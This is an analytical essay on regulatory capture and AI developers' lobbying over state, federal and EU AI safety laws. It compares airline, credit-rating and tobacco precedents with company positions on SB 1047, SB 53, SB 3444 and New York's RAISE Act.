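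Philip Morris's share of the cigarette market stayed close to half for the next decade, as its rivals had predicted. But its share had been about half before the law too, so it is hard to know how much difference the law made. The law didn't protect the company from a new kind of product. The e-cigarette maker Juul grew quickly in a market that the FDA had barely begun to regulate, and in December 2018 Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of Juul.

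### Airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

In September 2026 the commentator Erick Erickson used American airlines as a warning about AI. His column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), said that the airlines had taken control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. (Trunk carriers flew the main routes between large cities.)

He is right about the outcome. Stigler had reported the same thing for the years up to 1971. In 1975, a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that the board had granted none of the 79 applications it received from would-be scheduled airlines between 1950 and 1974. Mergers had meanwhile reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to 10. The board did license some smaller airlines after the Second World War, but mainly for local routes.

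Erickson is less accurate about how this happened. He describes capture as what companies resort to when they can't repeal a law, but the airlines' trade association had campaigned for the 1938 law that created the board's powers. The law gave existing airlines permanent rights to their routes, but it didn't forbid new airlines. The board could admit any competent applicant whose service "public convenience and necessity" required. The board closed the industry through its own decisions on one application after another.

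Passengers paid higher fares as a result. Airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length. Yet the protected airlines made only modest profits. They could not compete on fares, which the board also controlled, so they competed with extra flights and better meals, and many of their planes flew half empty. Most of them still fought deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978.

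### The approved credit-rating agencies

The same month, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, argued against letting a few leading AI companies set safety standards for everyone, comparing the idea to the regulation of credit-rating agencies. By his account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designated three agencies in 1975, never published criteria for joining them, and 25 years later still had only three. Those three then gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis.

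Gomez's numbers are correct but incomplete. The SEC recognised four more agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers had absorbed all four by the end of 2000. The SEC proposed formal criteria in 1997 but never adopted them, so each applicant had to persuade SEC staff to recognise it until Congress created a registration procedure in 2006.

The SEC seems to have created the designation to solve its own problem, not because the agencies lobbied for it. It wanted stockbrokers to hold less capital against safe bonds than against risky ones, and it had to specify whose ratings counted so that brokers couldn't find an agency that would call anything safe. This made the approved agencies' ratings valuable whether or not they were any good. Registration later let in several competitors, but Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings, which suggests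 that removing a barrier to entry doesn't necessarily restore competition.

Gomez is also right about the mortgage ratings. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. More competition may not have helped, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and can switch to another agency. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

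### Have technology companies behaved differently?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, doubts that these precedents apply to the technology industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent ...". He thinks large technology firms have more often found ways to profit from existing rules. He worries more that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professions threatened by AI would use a central regulator to hold the technology back.

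In March 2019, ten months after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the *Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability, and that more countries should adopt laws like the GDPR. Facebook had already paid to comply with the GDPR, so similar laws elsewhere would have cost it less than firms starting from nothing. Two years later, Zuckerberg told Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity for what users post only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful material. Facebook employed thousands of people to find such material, which a small forum could not afford to do.

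But Zuckerberg also suggested that requirements for such systems could vary with a platform's size, which a company trying to burden small rivals has no reason to offer. Data portability would have made it easier for users to leave Facebook. In 2021, a House committee took up a package of antitrust bills, including one that would have required the largest platforms to provide data portability, and Facebook opposed the package. Its opposition fits the charge that companies endorse regulation in general but resist specific rules better than the charge that they use regulation to shut out rivals.

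Ball's claim therefore holds as a description of what technology companies have usually done, though Facebook's proposal on immunity comes close to an exception. It is weaker as a prediction about AI. For most of the period he has in mind, Congress hardly regulated the internet, so the companies' easiest course was to leave the law as it was. But frontier AI developers expect governments to act, and at least one has called for licensing.

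### What carries over to AI

The GDPR's effect on vendors could easily recur with AI. A hospital or bank that is responsible for the AI model it uses may choose one from OpenAI or Google over one from a company its lawyers have never heard of, even if that company complies fully. The risk is greatest under laws that put duties on customers. The EU AI Act puts some duties on organisations that use AI, while the new laws in California, New York and Illinois apply mainly to large developers.

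The airline case is a reason to worry about licences in particular. Even if the law sets a fair test, an agency that decides each application and hears mostly from existing companies can keep every new one out. Altman's 2023 proposal would have given an agency similar power over the most capable models. A duty to publish a safety framework gives officials no comparable power to reject applicants.

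In credit ratings, the market for evaluators closed to new firms, and something similar could happen in the market for AI auditors. When Illinois starts to require audits, it can avoid the SEC's first mistake by publishing criteria that a new auditor can meet. The other problem, that companies choose and pay their own evaluators, is harder to fix, and having more auditors might make it worse.

Tobacco is the least useful precedent. Cigarettes change little from one decade to the next, so an exemption for existing brands keeps its value, whereas an exemption for existing AI models would lose its value. Weaker competition may also affect the public differently. If it raises cigarette prices, some people will smoke less and live longer, but higher prices for a useful AI model would mostly just hurt its users.

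The GDPR also applied to one-person app developers, but no developer that small trains frontier models. The airlines' protection worked because a foreign airline couldn't start flying between Chicago and New York. American companies can already download capable Chinese models, so a rule that shut out only domestic rivals would leave an AI incumbent facing much of the competition it had hoped to avoid.

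## How did the companies respond to liability and duties before release?

Rules that delay a release or make a developer pay for harm can cost far more than rules about publishing documents, so if the double-standard critique is right, companies should resist them hardest. Three proposals test this. EU legislators considered labelling general-purpose AI models "high-risk". California's SB 1047 would have required safety measures before release and exposed developers to lawsuits. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, offered developers protection from lawsuits.

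### The "high-risk" label in Europe

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act put its heaviest duties on particular uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, but made no special provision for models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a brief from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued that the law had to deal with these models. In 2022 EU legislators considered treating such systems as high-risk, which would have held OpenAI to strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight, whatever its customers did with its models.

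*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests to describe OpenAI's response. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that "more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". An official who knew about the meeting complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

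OpenAI responded that September in a seven-page white paper. It wrote that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but conceded that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have covered any system whose text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It wanted to update models for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess the changes. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions for a person to check. OpenAI pointed to the measures it already took voluntarily, including banning harmful uses and monitoring the applications that customers built.

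OpenAI got much of this. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't include the amendment or describe general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. It created a separate category for "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category.

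OpenAI's influence on this outcome is harder to establish. ChatGPT came out two months after the white paper and took EU legislators by surprise (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*), so they had their own reasons to rethink the draft. OpenAI also did not escape regulation, because the final Act sets specific obligations for general-purpose models and classes a narrower group of the most capable ones as posing "systemic risk" (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). Developers of models in that group must evaluate them and report serious incidents.

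Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose models. Both companies build such models and stood to benefit, but the US government made the same case. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes an informal paper in which the government called the proposed duties "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may not know how or where its customers use a model.

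That is true. A recruitment firm knows that it is using OpenAI's model to sort job applicants. But it can't inspect the data OpenAI trained the model on or retrain the model to remove a bias. Mozilla therefore wanted developers and their customers to share responsibility, which seems right to me because each can prevent problems that the other can't.

 If the whole burden had fallen on customers, many small firms would have been answering for flaws in models built by much larger ones.

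Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now read the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it odd that OpenAI boasted about its safeguards but resisted making them a legal minimum. His complaint supports the double-standard critique and counts against the ladder critique, because a company that wanted to shut out rivals should have welcomed its own practices becoming law.

The white paper conflicts less with Altman's Senate testimony than it seems to. OpenAI wrote it eight months before he proposed licences, and he wanted them for much more powerful systems than GPT-3, so a person could consistently hold both views. His remarks in London later that May are harder to reconcile with his testimony. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said that it had no plans to leave.

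### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, a level that no developer was known to have reached. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill provided for outside audits and put the state's Attorney General in charge of enforcement, according to an analysis for the California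 State Assembly.

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the changes replaced a criminal penalty with a civil one and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

On 21 August, about a week before the final votes, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon supported the aim of "ensuring that frontier AI systems are developed and deployed safely". But he argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws, and of engineers and entrepreneurs leaving California. Wiener called it a "tired argument" that companies would leave, since the bill would apply to anyone offering services to Californians.

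Kwon asked for no amendments. He objected to the powers the bill gave state agencies but did not dispute any of its specific duties. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis, expanded access to computing for research and supported AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it.

Meta objected to the substance of the bill in a June letter quoted in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent. He argued that this would discourage companies from releasing open models and leave start-ups with only a handful to choose from. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. LAist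 noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters.

Anthropic judged the bill favourably without endorsing it, so accounts that call the company just a supporter or just neutral are misleading. In July it had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, did not ask Newsom in the letter to sign the bill. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls having had "mixed feelings".

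Anthropic mostly asked for less enforcement before anything had gone wrong. It objected to the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued detailed guidance, and to the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. Legislators removed the division from the bill and narrowed the power. They did not accept Anthropic's requests to drop a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers, to allow more time for reporting incidents, or to narrow the whistleblower protections, which it thought people could abuse. Anthropic was the developer most favourable to the bill, but it openly criticised a part of it that its larger rivals had mostly left alone.

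These amendments weakened SB 1047, but Anthropic praised the amended bill's liability provisions, under which a court deciding whether a developer should pay for a catastrophe could consider the quality of its safety protocol. Anthropic wrote that disclosure alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval, so the law needed "harder incentives", possibly including stronger liability. A company that wanted only to look responsible could more easily have supported disclosure and opposed the rest, which counts against the sceptical view that Anthropic wanted credit for supporting a weakened law.

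Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a very large computing cluster, said on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill. He had called for AI regulation for years, so his support may have been sincere. But he was also suing OpenAI, and a law that slowed the leading companies might have helped xAI, which was founded only the year before. Either way, his support doesn't fit the simple account that established firms want rules and challengers oppose them.

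Wiener replied that the bill required only "the safety testing that they have repeatedly and publicly committed to perform", KQED reported. He was largely right about testing. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, and Kwon cited OpenAI's in the letter opposing the bill. But the bill would also have let a court decide whether the tests were good enough and made the company pay if they weren't, and a promise to run tests includes neither. A company could intend to keep its promise and still fear how a prosecutor or jury would interpret it.

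That fear doesn't make the promise an adequate substitute for the law. As Anthropic pointed out, some developers had not adopted a safety protocol, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 votes to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations" and objected that voluntary commitments are not enforceable.

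Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act. He may have had reasons he didn't state, and the companies had lobbied hard, but they also had prominent allies who didn't work for them. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a long critique, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She and Nancy Pelosi, another ally, represented districts in or near Silicon Valley, so they weren't disinterested either. Still, the veto alone is poor evidence that the companies captured the process.

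### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026 the Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have exempted a developer from liability for a "critical harm" it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on its tests. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

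The bill and SB 1047 applied to similar models and called for similar documents, but they treated liability in opposite ways.

| | California SB 1047 | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million |
| Safety protocol | Compulsory | A condition of protection from lawsuits |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | None |
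| If a model causes a catastrophe | The developer may have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care | The developer pays only if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or failed to meet the conditions |
| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Testified in favour, then disavowed the shield |
| Anthropic's position | Benefits "likely" exceed costs | Opposed |

Suppose that a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, overlooks a dangerous ability in its model, and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon that kills 200 people. The victims' families might win damages from the developer under ordinary negligence law, but they would get nothing under SB 3444 if the developer had followed its own published protocol. If the weapon had killed or seriously injured only 50 people and done little property damage, the bill's liability shield would not have applied and the families could have sued.

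There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability for catastrophes, because no company can insure against unlimited losses. Since 1957, American law has capped what nuclear power companies owe for an accident, but it also makes them buy insurance and contribute to a common fund so that victims receive something. SB 3444 included no such fund. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that intent or recklessness was not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities, for which a company may have to pay even if it was not at fault.

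OpenAI testified for the bill. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported the company's support in April. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said a good transparency law should not offer "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

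Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic may have had a competitive reason to support it, since that liability might have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, which doesn't allow children to use its consumer products. But Anthropic also turned down SB 3444's shield, which would have benefited it as much as any developer of its size.

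OpenAI changed course in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," in written testimony published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had been silent on the safe harbor, she said, and "some took it as an endorsement".

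Her explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 would have had almost nothing left to support without the liability shield. Developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the shield. According to Transformer, Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The bill also resembles OpenAI's earlier lobbying. In August 2025, the company's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom about counting federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 contained such a provision, which let a developer with a similar protocol of its own satisfy the bill's conditions by accepting the EU's code of practice or letting a federal agency test its models.

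OpenAI may have wanted that provision and regarded the shield as something to bargain away. A reader commenting on Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, suggested that sponsors often file best-case wording to leave room to negotiate. If so, the episode would be less alarming, but OpenAI would still have been willing to open negotiations with near-immunity for mass deaths.

SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate sent it back to a committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261.

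### Is federal law the better venue?

Much of OpenAI's case against SB 1047 is reasonable. The federal government has the classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, and fifty state laws would cost more to follow than one federal law. Even Anthropic agreed that national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but it doubted that Congress would act in time and suggested that California could use federal guidance in the meantime.

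Anthropic was right about timing. In April 2026 OpenAI told Munis that it would keep working with the states in the absence of federal legislation. The argument for federal rather than state rules is only as strong as the chance of passing a federal law, and in August 2024 anything like SB 1047 had little chance in Congress.

A company that sincerely believes safety rules should be federal should support federal rules as demanding as the state ones it opposes. OpenAI named no federal bill with comparable duties in 2024, and when Altman appeared before Congress the following May, he asked for a light-touch framework. In 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, a state bill about the same weapons and kinds of catastrophe that Kwon had said the federal government should handle. SB 3444 would have lapsed if federal law came to overlap with it, so OpenAI could say that it had only ever wanted states to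 prepare the way for federal law. But SB 1047 could have included a similar provision, and Kwon didn't ask for one.

The double-standard critique explains this record better than a belief in federal regulation does. OpenAI opposed a state law that increased its exposure to lawsuits and supported one that reduced it. Its later endorsement of SB 315 fits the critique less well, because that bill did not protect the company from liability. OpenAI may have changed its mind about state laws, or it may have given in after the criticism in April.

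### Would start-ups have suffered?

SB 1047 would have imposed few direct costs on start-ups, since hardly any could spend $100 million on training one model. Anthropic thought the bill would affect "larger entities" like itself and largely exempt smaller ones. So Meta and other large companies, which presented themselves as defenders of small business, were describing an indirect effect of the bill.

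The bill could still have affected start-ups indirectly, because many build on open models that Meta gives away. The final version didn't require developers to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, but Meta could still have faced a lawsuit over what somebody did with a modified version of its model. The trade groups that signed the letter in CCIA (2024) said this risk would rule out releasing large models openly. If Meta had stopped releasing models, start-ups would have had fewer to use and academics fewer to study.

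People without Meta's interests shared the worry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told Bloomberg Law that the bill "might protect the Big Tech" (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). Her institute receives money from Google and IBM, among others. Mozilla (2024) hosts a letter arguing that responsibility should reflect what developers and deployers can each do to cause or prevent harm. People had made the same point in the EU debate, and honest disagreement is enough to explain why it kept coming up.

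Li's remark is a version of the ladder critique, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, even though they had the resources to comply. If the bill had promised to protect them from competition, at least one of them should have wanted it to pass. Their objections don't rule out a wish to exclude rivals, because a law that exempts small firms and imposes liability on rich ones is a poor way to do that.

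### Do early rules miss the real risks?

Amodei objects that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might have required a lot of pointless work while missing the biggest dangers. He writes that Anthropic expected AI to become able to help people make biological weapons, or to behave dangerously on its own, but nobody knew then exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them.

He says this has already happened with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, the ones that turn out not to matter can take up 95 per cent of its effort, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. (The figure seems to be illustrative.) A company can revise its own policy, but a legislature may take years to revise a law. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, so that the information they produced could help legislators write more precise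 rules later.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against the final version of SB 1047, which named the harms to prevent and let each developer decide how to prevent them. Anthropic itself wrote in 2024 that the details of developers' protocols were "up to them". Judging by Amodei's 2026 proposal, the bill also named the right harms. His proposal would make developers test for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, and crimes committed by AI systems acting largely on their own.

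Amodei acknowledges that waiting also risks acting too late. In August 2024 Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. By 2026 he thought that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, had proved the danger, and he worried that governments' early responses were at least a year behind. A legislature that starts only when the evidence is clear will probably finish late. If SB 1047 had become law, audits and legal duties would already have been in place, and their faults might have begun to show. Whether people prefer to wait will depend on whether they think it is harder to repair a flawed law or to pass one in a hurry.

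Amodei's reasoning may be partly self-serving, since the delay also spared Anthropic some costs. But Anthropic had given much the same reasons in its letter a month before Newsom's decision, so Amodei didn't invent them afterwards to excuse the veto. In that letter, Anthropic predicted that stricter rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years". Less than two years later, Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside bodies and for a government power to block the release of models that fail, including Anthropic's own.

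## How did they respond to disclosure and audit laws?

After the veto of SB 1047, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed laws that mostly leave developers to decide what is safe but require them to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, hire outside auditors. The large developers split over these cheaper duties instead of fighting them as hard as they had fought SB 1047, and OpenAI changed its position within a year. This response does not fit the simplest form of the double-standard critique, which holds that companies oppose any rule that binds them.

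### California's SB 53

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

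California's SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model must be. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislative staff called this approach "very light-touch" and listed changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and protected contractors who raised concerns, including outside safety testers. The revised bill counted some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm.

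The cuts are better evidence of industry influence than the veto of SB 1047, because the legislature's own staff attributed them to opponents' objections. Whether they amount to capture depends on whether the earlier bill was better for the public. There is a fair case that it was better on audits, because the experts Newsom convened after the veto recommended third-party audits in their final report, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

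Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after those amendments and four days before the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7. Anthropic (2025) praised it for relying on disclosure and not on the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", which criticised SB 1047 more harshly than the company had when it wrote to Newsom at the time. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits, but it wanted developers to reveal more about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. That power was close to one that the bill's opponents had just succeeded in removing, which would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered.

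OpenAI worked against the bill without naming it. In his August letter to Newsom, Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code, and it was working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, so it would have counted as compliant immediately. Under Lehane's wording, a company that signed would have remained compliant even if it then broke its commitments.

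Lehane had a reasonable point about expertise, since a federal agency can use classified information to test whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons, and California can't. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily meet, which counts against the charge that incumbents use regulation to shut out rivals. The final law addressed his main concern more cautiously, by letting state officials accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

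Google and Meta were quieter. The staff analysis lists neither among the bill's registered supporters and opponents, and Anthropic is the only frontier developer it does list. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement. Both companies belong to the trade group CCIA, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry made its objections mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, so the public record probably understates the resistance.

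CCIA wrote its objections jointly with TechNet, another trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. The three groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, although it would be at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that had to pay it. They also complained that the bill's main duties left out small developers, which can build dangerous models too. This complaint fits the ladder critique, but it isn't clear evidence for it, because Newsom's experts had made the same point and extending a bill to more companies is also an effective way to increase opposition to it.

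### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers of those models who sign it agree to write a safety framework, send officials a report on each model, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The code carries no fines, but a developer that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

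OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, as did Mistral, a much smaller French developer. When Google signed, it warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's progress in AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

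Signing the code is weak evidence of what a company wants, because the Act binds every developer that offers models in Europe, whether or not it signs, and signatories get a clearer way to show that they comply. Meta's refusal is somewhat stronger evidence. The company had already published its own safety framework, and critics who allege a double standard would expect it to resist a formal version of a voluntary promise. But xAI's partial signature shows that a developer could dislike the code and still accept its safety duties.

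The code would also have been an imperfect substitute for SB 53, which requires developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions where necessary. Signatories of the code have to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much tougher than SB 53 and ended up close to it. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and both houses passed a later version, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version before it took effect.

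| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
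| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the cost of training computing power | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

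Trade groups started objecting while the bill was in committee. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA and others attacked the bill's "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" in a letter reported on 12 May (Bloomberg Law, *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks*, 2025). CCIA (2025) added that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, which it thought would especially threaten open-source AI. The AI Alliance (2025), an open-source group that includes Meta, warned that the bill would undermine New York's position as a centre of AI.

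Legislators partly addressed the complaint about liability for other people's actions. Under the version that passed, a developer would have been responsible for harm inflicted by others only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or safeguards could have prevented it. That would have protected most developers from liability for unlikely misuse. Meta would have had less reassurance, because a court might have decided that it could have prevented the harm by keeping control of its model.

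The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the American Innovators Network, which published a letter against the bill, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also criticized the bill, saying that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that it was "a real risk to smaller companies". The claim about smaller companies is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. But Clark may have been thinking of start-ups that spend that much before they earn much, since a $10 million fine would hurt them far more than it would hurt OpenAI.

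The New York legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

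The sponsors won back a few provisions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, counted from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. A new state office can write further rules. This power may matter most, because the office could require more disclosure without a new law. In return, the sponsors gave up the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026.

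Published accounts disagree about whether the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in New York requires an audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. Two legal commentaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, describe the signed law as including an annual audit.

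None of these accounts matches the bill texts. The audit was in the bill Gounardes introduced, but it isn't in the version both houses passed or in the final law, which only requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, lists revisions on 3 and 9 June 2025, so legislators must have dropped the audit by 9 June, before the bill reached Hochul. The trade groups' letter had come a few weeks earlier and may have contributed, but the dates alone can't establish that.

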